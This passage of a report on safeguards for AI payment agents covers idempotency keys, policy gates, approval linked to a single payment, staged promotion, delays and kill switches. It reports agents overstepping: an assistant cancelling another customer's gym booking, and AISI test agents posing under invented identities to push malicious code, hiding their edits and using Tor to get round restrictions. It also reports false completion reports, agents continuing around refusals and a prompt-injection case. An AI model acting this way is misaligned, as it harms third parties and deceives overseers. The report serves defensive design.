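| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The first request was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered the same request twice | 74% |

A more careful model would not solve the second problem, because an agent that checks and finds no payment cannot tell whether the request was lost or is just slow. If it always resends lost payments, it will sometimes resend slow ones too, unless it knows the longest possible delay and waits that long. In Li's tests, where some delays lasted up to two hours, waiting even an hour per run did not work as well as changing the service.

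A service can reduce duplicate actions by accepting an idempotency key, an identifier that the agent sends with a request and repeats with every retry. The service acts on each key only once. When every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and duplicates across the tests fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining duplicates, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when it retried. When software attached the keys automatically, the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once rose to 99%.

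The key has to identify the payment the company intended. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds it as a hash of the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and an approximate time. This works when the same agent retries quickly. But if a second agent takes over the job, or the retry falls into the next time period, the key changes and the bank treats the retry as a new payment. For an invoice, the company could instead use the invoice and instalment numbers, which stay the same no matter which agent pays or when.

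Retries also distort the gate's running total. If the gate releases the reservation when a payment times out, and the bank then completes the payment, the total is $4,900 too low and the gate may allow another payment in its place. If the gate counts every retry as a new payment, the total is too high and it may refuse a legitimate one. *Agent libOS* releases a reservation only when it can confirm that the operation never started, and otherwise charges the maximum. A payment gate could likewise keep the $4,900 reserved, under the same key, until the bank confirms whether the payment went through. It can't rely on the agent's report, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated something.

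### What a gate cannot catch

The rules so far work only if the action passes through the gate. If an administrator edits the payments database by hand, or an agent uses an old token it found in a file, as happened at PocketOS, the gate never receives the call. Bhadane and colleagues therefore keep the payment credential in the program that calls the gate, so that the agent cannot make the payment directly. The company still has to find the older programs and accounts that can make the same payment. By comparing the bank's records with the gate's log, it can detect some payments that bypassed the gate, but only after the money has gone.

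A gate also can't verify that a well-supported assessment is correct. It can check that the damage estimate exists, came from an approved garage and agrees with the other documents, but not that the repair really costs $7,200. If the software that read the estimate recorded the wrong number, the gate will produce the same wrong decision every time. The same problem arises if an agent's summary has replaced the underlying facts, as could happen in an underwriting file that Bhadane and colleagues describe.

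How often this check matters depends on the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* applied the same rules to records of two other models working without a gate. The rules would have stopped an action in 24 of 100 conversations with the larger model, but in only 7 of 200 with the smaller one. The smaller model's mistakes were mostly choosing the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details for a booking change that the policy allowed. A company that measures a gate's value with one model may get a very different result after switching to another.

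Finally, a gate applies only the rules that people have written. It would catch the overlooked Northgate credit note only if someone in finance had already written a rule that subtracts open credit notes from every invoice.

#### The gym booking

In August 2026, a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to book him into a popular gym class. According to a commentary in SC Media, the assistant, which used the agent software OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude, found it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported that the assistant booked classes months beyond the normal limit.

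The man later asked the assistant to move him up a waiting list. The assistant cancelled the place of the customer ahead of him, which moved him from fourth to third. The booking system allowed this because it did not check whether the person cancelling a reservation was the person who had made it. The assistant could not reverse the cancellation.

The gym presumably never meant to let customers cancel each other's places, but its server did not enforce that rule. Checking on the server that the logged-in customer owned the reservation would have stopped this assistant and anyone else who tried. SC Media's commentary warns brokers about the same weakness, where the customer's screen shows an order limit but the server accepts larger orders. A person using the screen never notices this, but an agent that sends requests directly to the server may discover it while looking for a way to finish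 its task.

A gate on the man's side could have helped only if somebody had foreseen the danger. Few people would think to write a rule against cancelling other people's reservations before asking for a place in a gym class, though the rule seems obvious now. The gate would also have needed data on who owned each reservation, which was in the gym's system. A broader rule, such as holding every cancellation until the man confirmed it, would have been easier to write and would probably have worked, but he would also have had to confirm cancellations of his own classes.

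The day after the news broke, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber-security agency, recommended that a person review and approve an agent's actions, particularly those that might affect other users, and that companies check who is using their services (ASD, 2026). It also advised individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks, though the man could reasonably have thought that booking a gym class was low-risk.

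## Human approval and separation of duties

The Australian agency's advice to have a person approve an agent's actions resembles the accounting practice of separating duties. In an accounts-payable department, one employee usually adds suppliers, another approves invoices and a third releases payments. Someone else often compares the ledger with the bank statement afterwards.

An agent with tools for all of these jobs can complete a fraudulent payment on its own. Suppose a forged email convinces the manufacturer's agent that Northgate now bills through a new subsidiary. The agent creates the supplier, approves its invoice and sends the money. An auditor would later find a registered supplier, an approved invoice and a payment that all agree, because all three come from the same mistake. According to PYMNTS, the emerging rule in finance departments is that no one should be able to request,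 approve and execute the same payment.

Giving each job to a different agent only partly restores the separation of duties. If all the agents run on the same model and read the same forged email, they may well make the same mistake, and an administrator who can change all their prompts still controls the whole process. Whoever releases the money needs a separate credential and evidence the preparing agent could not have altered, such as the phone number Northgate gave the company years ago.

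### Tying an approval to one payment

A person's approval is of little use if the agent can change the payment afterwards. For the October invoice, a sound approval would work like this:

1. The agent submits the payment. The payment system stores the amount, the payee and the bank account in a record that the agent cannot edit.
2. A screen that runs on ordinary code reads this record and shows the accountant €18,400.00, Northgate Bearings and the account ending 0932. It does not rely on the agent's summary.
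3. The accountant confirms with a fingerprint on her own phone, which the agent cannot operate. A button on her computer would be weaker, because an agent that controls her browser could click it.
4. Software computes a code from the three details and stores it with her approval.
5. Just before sending the money, the payment system computes the code again from the outgoing payment. If any detail has changed, the codes differ, the approval is void and the accountant has to decide again.
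6. The system marks the approval as used, so it cannot release a second payment.

EU law already requires something similar for many online payments. Under the second Payment Services Directive, a bank must normally authenticate the payer with at least two independent elements, such as a phone and a fingerprint. For remote payments, it must also link the authentication to a specific amount and payee, which Delegated Regulation 2018/389 calls dynamic linking. The bank must tell the payer the amount and the payee, protect the displayed information from tampering, and generate a code that is valid only for the payment the payer agreed to. If the amount or the payee changes, the code becomes invalid.

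Under this rule, the bank would have to reject the code if a compromised agent changed €18,400 to €81,400 after the accountant confirmed. A company that copies the rule for its own approvals should include the account number in the code, because a thief can keep Northgate's name and change only the account.

The regulation is looser for businesses than for shoppers. It allows banks to skip this authentication for dedicated corporate payment channels if the regulator is satisfied that they are equally secure, so the manufacturer's payments may be exempt. It also allows one code to cover a batch of payments, as long as the code is specific to the total and to the listed payees. On that wording, an agent could move €5,000 from one listed supplier to another and the code might still match. Large batches are also hard to review, because the person releasing one sees a total and a very long list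 of payments. The 14 batches that Coupa's agent assembled contained an average of 171 payments, worth about $1.4 million.

Linking an approval to a payment guarantees that the company sends what the accountant approved. It does not help her notice the missing credit note, and it does not account for later changes elsewhere in the file, which the policy gate has to check.

### Citigroup's $81 trillion credit

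Separate reviewers can all miss an obvious error, even when no AI agent is involved. In April 2024, Citigroup meant to send $280 to a customer's account but credited it with $81 trillion. A payments employee missed the error, and so did a second official whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, according to Fortune (2025), which cited the Financial Times. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later.

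No money left Citigroup in its $81 trillion error, unlike in its mistaken Revlon payment of 2020. Citigroup said that the error was between two of its own ledger accounts, that a payment of this size could not have gone through, and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). According to an internal report, the bank had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in the year of the error, down from 13 the year before.

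Citigroup had separated the duties, but the official who checked the transaction was looking at the same wrong figure as the employee who had handled it. The third employee was looking at account balances, where the error appeared in a different form. Adding a second approver to an agent's payments may protect a company less than it expects if both approvers read the same screen. The company would probably be better protected if one person compared the payment with the invoice and another compared the day's total with the bank balance. A fixed limit on the amount would have caught Citigroup's error without anyone having to notice it.

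### How often people catch an agent's bad action

Most of the evidence on how people review agents comes from programming, where agents ask for permission to run commands. The most quoted figure, from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that users of the company's coding agent approve 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

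Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

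The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a live database might do better. Anthropic also used the results to justify replacing prompts with its own product. But the decline over a session is hard to explain by the artificial setting alone, and is what one would expect if people tire of approving.

Reports of real damage also suggest that reviewers tire. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Software practitioners who keep approving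 may be tired or under pressure to deliver, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), so a company should not take repeated approval as a sign of trust in the agent.

#### Showing the reviewer more

Better information can help the person approving an action. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied actions that look harmless alone but complete something the user has forbidden. In their example, a user asks an agent to send an external auditor only summary totals of supplier invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user sees no sign of a problem in the approval prompt.

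Eighty unpaid volunteers each used one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restrictions.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
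| Those details, the user's original restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence stating their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the fourth screen showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The volunteer had to judge whether that broke the restriction. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Arranging them better brought a further gain of about eight percentage points, which could be due to chance. The arrangement did not help when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. In those cases, volunteers approved 7 of 30 forbidden requests with each of the two fullest screens.

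In Hossain and colleagues' test, half the requests were forbidden, and volunteers using the best screen still approved 24.2% of those. Real reviewers may see only one bad payment in several hundred. Anthropic's testers, who saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones, did far worse than the volunteers did with the plainest screen. The tasks and people differed, so the comparison is rough, but an accountant on an ordinary working day may well approve more than 24.2% of bad payments.

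### A classifier instead of a prompt

Anthropic replaced most permission prompts with a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead. The agent can read files and edit them inside the user's project without a check. For other actions, the classifier makes a fast first pass that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower second pass over anything it flagged. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. The agent therefore cannot argue for its own request, and instructions hidden in a web page do not reach the classifier directly.

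Anthropic tested it on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 constructed attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The first pass alone missed only 6.6% of the 52 but blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, so Anthropic accepted more misses to interrupt users far less often.

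In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, it could treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A request in a finance department to "sort out the Northgate account" could be similarly ambiguous.

The classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers, a far larger share than the testers did. It missed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. Requiring both the classifier and a tester to approve a command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

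The classifier does much worse when the user's authorisation is unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested an earlier version on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted target or the risk was not. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the classifier missed 81% of the dangerous actions in 128 such scenarios, partly because it did not check file edits, which the agent could use to make harmful changes. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use. But a payment agent's costly errors are often similar to these, such as a permitted action applied to the wrong invoice or account.

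Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The classifier also depends on a model's judgment, unlike a policy gate with fixed rules, so a company should not use it as the only limit on payments.

### What financial supervisors expect in 2026

Financial supervisors want people to oversee agents, though their requirements are less specific than "human in the loop" suggests. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, lists agents acting without human validation and approval as a risk. It suggests that firms consider where to place human oversight and how to track and restrict agents' actions, but it does not specify which actions need approval. A January follow-up, FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026), states that its observations create no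 new legal requirements.

FINRA's Rule 3110 requires every firm, whether or not it uses AI, to have a reasonably designed supervisory system tailored to its business. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said in October that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI" and that FINRA wants accountable people looking at the results, according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. A brokerage that lets an agent trade without human approval does not automatically break a rule, but it cannot blame the agent if its supervision is inadequate.

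In its June draft guidance, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, proposed human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above set thresholds, according to GMA Network. The final guidance of October 15 added that firms should oversee higher-risk uses more intensively and set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. The guidance is not binding. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the June draft, describes it as a menu of practices and leaves room for firms to do less if they are smaller or their uses are less risky.

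The FSB also dropped a line from the draft that told firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees", explaining that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, still find the comparison with employees useful. They recommend adapting staff controls to agents, backing written instructions with technical limits, and regularly testing whether agents defer to human approval. The two positions are compatible in practice, because a company can apply its staff rules on separation of duties to agents without assuming that an agent will hesitate where a clerk would.

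Critics think much of this oversight exists only on paper. Schwab (2026), in *4 questions to help advisors avoid AI tools with risky embedded flaws*, called "human in the loop" an increasingly vague catchphrase that AI providers use as a verbal safety net. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* makes a similar argument from a security perspective. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* argued that the limits of human review at scale had already shaped the June draft.

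The strength of the critics' case depends mostly on how many requests each person has to review. A developer who faces hundreds of prompts in a session cannot review them seriously, and the 13.6% figure is strong evidence that people stop trying. An accountant with forty invoices a day can look at each one, unless the company gives her four hundred because the agent works faster. Supervisors also have a reason to want a named approver even if she misses errors, because somebody has to answer for the payment. But a company that relies on her approval to prevent errors should first find out how many she catches.

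### Reserving approval for rare, costly actions

The FSB's triggers are a compromise between reviewing every action and reviewing none. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual design. A gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether they are reversible, and a person decides only on those that the rules neither block nor allow.

This should give the reviewer more time for each decision and increase the share of requests she sees that are worth refusing. Anthropic found that users who approved 97% of individual prompts rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so people do push back when they are asked less often and can understand what they are approving. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the 39% does not measure how well people spot danger.

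Yan (2026) ran a more direct test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with discouraging results. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying travel insurance for $12 or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. For a second group, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven that exceeded the task, to the participants. A third group set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

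| Who decided | Prompts per person | Approval rate when asked about an out-of-task action | Out-of-task actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| A model first, then the person | 10 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 10.9 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

Removing the routine prompts did not make people more careful. In the second group, seven in ten prompts concerned something nobody had asked for, and participants still approved almost half of those. The third group did worst. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then usually approved the requests when prompted. The experiment doesn't show why, but setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

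These results are weaker evidence about payments than they might seem. The session took about 11 minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, so there was little for fewer prompts to relieve. Many of the extra actions were low-stakes, and participants may have wanted them. Participants did distinguish between harmless and risky extras. In the group that decided every time, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. An accountant reviewing a €200,000 payment has a clearer standard and more reason to care than these participants did.

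Besides fewer prompts, the reviewer needs the facts that would justify a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing in the prompt whether the action is reversible. The agent must also be unable to work around a refusal. One practitioner in that study refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limit. A company can check its reviewers much as Anthropic checked its testers, by occasionally inserting a fake payment that they should refuse and that the system will never send, even if they approve it.

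Requiring human approval for payments above €10,000 is easy to explain to a supervisor, but it works only alongside the running totals that catch split payments. The threshold also misses actions that move no money, such as changing Northgate's bank account. An administrator can reverse that change in seconds, so a rule based on reversibility would let it through too. A person should still approve it, because every later payment to Northgate depends on it, and suppliers change banks rarely enough that someone can phone the supplier each time.

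## Releasing authority in stages and stopping an agent

Phoning a supplier before each change to its bank account is practical because such changes are rare. Ordinary payments are frequent, and a company that uses an agent to save work will eventually let some go out unreviewed. It can give the agent more authority in steps as its record improves, which limits the damage while the company is still learning how good the agent is. It can also delay individual actions so that people have time to cancel them, which still helps years later when a trusted agent makes its first serious mistake.

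### Promoting an agent in steps

The manufacturer could promote its accounts-payable agent in four steps.

| Step | What the agent does | What a mistake costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Pays old or invented invoices in a copy of the payment system | Nothing, if the copy has no connection to the outside |
| Running beside staff | Drafts payments for today's invoices while accountants pay them as usual | Staff time spent comparing the two |
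| Live, with low caps | Pays invoices of up to €500 | Up to €500 a payment |
| Live, with wider caps | Pays invoices of up to €20,000 | Up to €20,000 a payment |

Running the agent beside staff, often called shadow running, tests it on real work, but comparing its payments with theirs can mislead. If the agent deducts a credit note that the accountant overlooked, the difference looks like the agent's error until somebody checks the file. If both overlook it, the payments match and the company records a success. Because the agent's payments never reach a bank, the company also learns nothing about lost replies or duplicate requests.

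OpenAI releases its own models in similar stages. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model moves from research to employee use and then to public release, and each move requires a safety review. During research, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. OpenAI held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

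OpenAI's reviews cover the safeguards as well as the model, and the manufacturer's should too. While the agent's cap is €500, no live payment reaches the gate's rule for payments above €20,000, so the company has to test that rule separately before it raises the cap. It should also decide beforehand what would move the agent back a stage. One obvious reason would be the software vendor replacing the model behind the agent, because the clean record was built with the old model.

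### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent makes n payments in a trial without a mistake. If it fails at random with probability p each time, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a record this clean would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the bound on the failure rate is 1%, so an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day could still fail 100 times a day.

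| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The agent's true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the trial can't show that. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the company would need about 475 trials, instead of 300, to lower it to 1%.

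At forty invoices a day, the manufacturer's agent completes 300 payments in about eight working days. A 1% failure rate would mean an average of two bad payments in a five-day week. Those two could cost at most €1,000 under a €500 cap, compared with €40,000 under a €20,000 cap. Lowering the upper bound on the failure rate to 0.1% would take 75 working days without a bad payment. The company can match the cap to the evidence, for example by raising it tenfold only after ten times as many clean payments.

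All of this depends on finding the agent's mistakes. A wrong payment that nobody notices counts as a run without errors, and an overpaid supplier may be slow to report it.

### Why trials can mislead

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent and that each has the same chance of failure as a live action. Small invoices tend to have fewer lines and fewer credit notes than large ones, so 300 clean payments under a €500 cap are weak evidence of how the agent will handle an invoice for €18,400. They are also less informative if all 300 came from three suppliers, because an agent that can read one of Northgate's invoices can probably read the next hundred. Fraud is even harder to sample, because a thief has no reason to send a forged email to a simulation and little reason to target an agent that can pay only €500. SC Media's commentary pointed out that no evaluation can represent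 every condition that an agent will meet in live use.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. If it becomes more careful, its record will make it look safer than it is, but if it treats the test as a game in which nothing matters, its record may make it look less safe.

#### The AISI runs

Researchers often can't tell which of these has happened. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking exercise on simulated company networks, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

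In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

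AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test. Its evidence so far is mixed.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that is not the rate to expect from an agent at work, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope, but agents also overstepped in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

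The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI has had the same problem in training, where its models used an internal software store to pass notes between separate runs. The company acknowledged that this can undermine the assumption of independent samples, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*. If agents share notes, 300 clean runs may count as far fewer in the formula, and a single bad idea can spoil many runs.

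The incident also shows a risk in the first step of promotion. The networks in AISI's exercise were simulated, but the internet connection was real. If the manufacturer tests its agent on invented invoices but leaves the email tool connected, the agent can still email real suppliers.

### Holding a single action

A company can hold an action as a draft, in a batch or behind a delay. A draft payment isn't sent until somebody releases it. A batch lists many changes together before any of them takes effect. This can reveal a pattern that no single change would, such as twelve suppliers' bank details all changing to the same account on the same afternoon.

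A delayed action takes effect unless someone cancels it, whereas a draft has no effect if nobody looks at it. Delays therefore take much less of people's time than drafts, but they protect the company only if someone notices the problem before the delay ends.

#### Railway's 48-hour window

Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's database, uses both a list and a delay when a customer deletes a storage volume from its website. The process runs on Temporal, software that keeps a history of each job so that a two-day wait can survive a server crash. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, describes the steps:

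1. The user makes changes on the website, which collects them in a pending list. When the user deploys the list, the website sends it to the server as a single patch.
2. The server checks that the user may access this environment. For a destructive change, the user must also be an administrator and pass a second login check if they have set one up.
3. The server starts a deletion job, which records who asked and marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours away.
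4. The job emails the administrators.
5. The job waits. If someone sends a cancellation, it clears the deletion time and restores the volume.
6. If 48 hours pass without a cancellation, a second job destroys the data on disk and cleans up the records.

If an error interrupts the job, it clears the deletion time and reports the failure, so an error tends to leave the volume marked as in use.

The code that decides whether to start this job has the opposite default. In the version Abdelwahab published, it deletes the volume immediately if the request does not ask for a delay, or if the user or the patch number is missing. A safer version would refuse or delay an incomplete request. The PocketOS deletion had exposed a larger gap. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288*, requests through Railway's API skipped the delay entirely at the time.

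A signal can also override the wait. In Abdelwahab's simplified code, the deletion starts at once if the job receives a signal that neither delays nor cancels it. This is useful for a customer who is sure they want the data gone. But an agent whose credential can both request a deletion and override the wait could delete data without any delay, so the company should reserve the override for people. The warning email needs similar protection, because an agent that tidies its user's inbox could archive it.

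A 48-hour window can also expire before the weekend ends. If an agent deletes a volume at six on Friday evening, the data is permanently lost at six on Sunday evening, perhaps before anyone has read the email. Counting the window in working hours would fix this.

Delay suits deletion because data rarely has to be destroyed the same day. It also suits many supplier payments, since an invoice with 30 days to pay can wait until tomorrow. It is a poor choice for removing a thief's access, because the thief keeps that access during the wait. The facts can also change during the wait, so the gate has to check the action again when the delay ends.

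### How much an agent can lose before it stops

If an agent makes many bad payments in a row, the loss depends on how fast it pays and how long it runs:

loss before halt = payments per second × amount per payment × (detection time + halt time)

An agent that wrongly sends twenty $500 payments a second loses the company $10,000 a second. If a program takes 50 seconds to detect the problem and another 10 to stop the agent, the company loses $600,000.

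If a rate limit allows only one payment a second, the agent spends $30,000 in the same minute. A total budget limits the loss even if nobody notices the problem. With a daily budget of $50,000, the gate refuses every payment after the first hundred, which the agent would send in five seconds without a rate limit.

A circuit breaker shortens the detection and halt times. It stops the agent's actions when a measurement crosses a set level, and they stay stopped until a person resets it. The manufacturer could measure how many payments the bank rejects in ten minutes, or compare the number of payments with the number of matched invoices. The level is hard to choose. A level based on a quiet week will trip the breaker on the last day of the month, when everyone gets paid, and staff who have to reset the breaker every month will soon raise the level or switch the breaker off. Running the agent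 alongside staff for a full month shows the company what a normal peak looks like.

Revoking the agent's credential stops it more thoroughly, but a service that accepts signed tokens until they expire may keep accepting the agent's token for an hour. At $10,000 a second, that hour would cost $36 million. Blocking payments at the program that holds the bank credential is quicker, because every payment has to pass through it.

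#### Actions already in flight

When the stop takes effect, some payments are still in the company's queue, and staff can cancel them. The company has sent others to the bank but has not received a reply. It has to ask the bank about each of these, using the payment's original identifier, and must not assume that the stop prevented the payment. If the bank has completed a payment, the company has to try to recover the money.

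Stopping an agent should also freeze every action it has scheduled, because a deletion with a 48-hour timer will still happen if the company forgets to cancel it. The stop should cover any sub-agents too, since they may keep working through their own lists after the orchestrator has stopped.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stockbrokers faced this problem long before AI agents did. Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its order-routing software ran out of control for 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, set out the causes in its settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

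Knight was adding code for a new trading programme that opened that morning. It had installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked the work. The new code reused an old switch, which on the missed server still turned on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That function split a large order into small ones and was supposed to stop once the large order was filled. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted how much had been filled and had not retested the rest, so the server kept sending small orders after the large one was filled.

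The software made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders. It made about 1,500 trades a second for 45 minutes and lost an average of $115 on each.

The staged release did not limit the loss because Knight staged only the installation. No order could use the new function until the programme opened, and that morning all eight servers were live with no cap on what they could trade. If Knight had switched the servers on one at a time, each with a low trading limit, the eighth would still have failed, but the limit would have contained the loss.

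Knight could have noticed the problem earlier. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the disused function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such emails. After the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a limit of $2 million. Knight had not connected that limit to the software that sent the orders, and the monitoring screen did not show the limit.

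Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run the old function as well. Disconnecting the system first would have cost Knight some business that morning, but far less than $460 million. An agent's operators could make the same mistake by restoring an earlier prompt or model while the agent is still paying people.

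#### The trading rules

US Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already covered much of this. It requires brokers with direct access to a market to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that appear to be duplicates or wrong in price or size. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. In March 2012, because of an unnoticed drafting error, Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

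The EU's rules come closer to describing staged release. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/589, an investment firm must set limits before it deploys a trading algorithm, including on the number and value of orders, the positions the algorithm may build up and the number of markets it may use. The firm must have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. Its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The regulation also requires a control that disables a strategy after a preset number of repeated executions until a designated employee turns it back on.

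### What carries over to agents

A company can copy most of these controls directly. The SEC criticised Knight for not comparing the orders that left its router with those that had entered it, and a finance department can compare payments with invoices in the same way. The law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally (WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*). For an agent, the breaker should therefore respond to the payments themselves, without waiting for the agent to report a problem.

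The five-second alert is harder to copy because software can compare an order's price or size with a limit almost instantly, but a person or another model has to read the file to work out whether a payment is what the manager meant. A breaker will catch an agent that pays the same invoice 400 times, but probably not one that overlooks a credit note twice a week.

Controls triggered by repetition also miss some of the worst actions. The PocketOS deletion took one request, so no rate limit or breaker could have acted in time. The loss formula doesn't help either, because the first call causes the whole loss. The company needs to refuse or delay such an action before it runs.

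A stop has to cover every route to the money, because an agent may look for another route when one is blocked. Knight's software did not do this, but the agent that targeted the open-source project in AISI's exercise used Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the manufacturer's breaker blocks only the payment tool, its agent could pay through the bank's website instead.

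The losses also differ, because Knight ended the morning with shares it could sell at a loss, while a company that has paid a thief has nothing to sell.

### OpenAI's 35-second halt

OpenAI's *Control Room* gives one of the few published halt times for AI agents. It describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Each job must send an identifier with every request for model output, and the program that runs the model then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a person or a monitoring system marks its identifier as terminated, and every later request fails. OpenAI put the check in the program that runs the model because researchers constantly write and change their own job code, which makes that code a bad place for a safety control, according to Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*. The delay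 arises because the system briefly stores earlier answers to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

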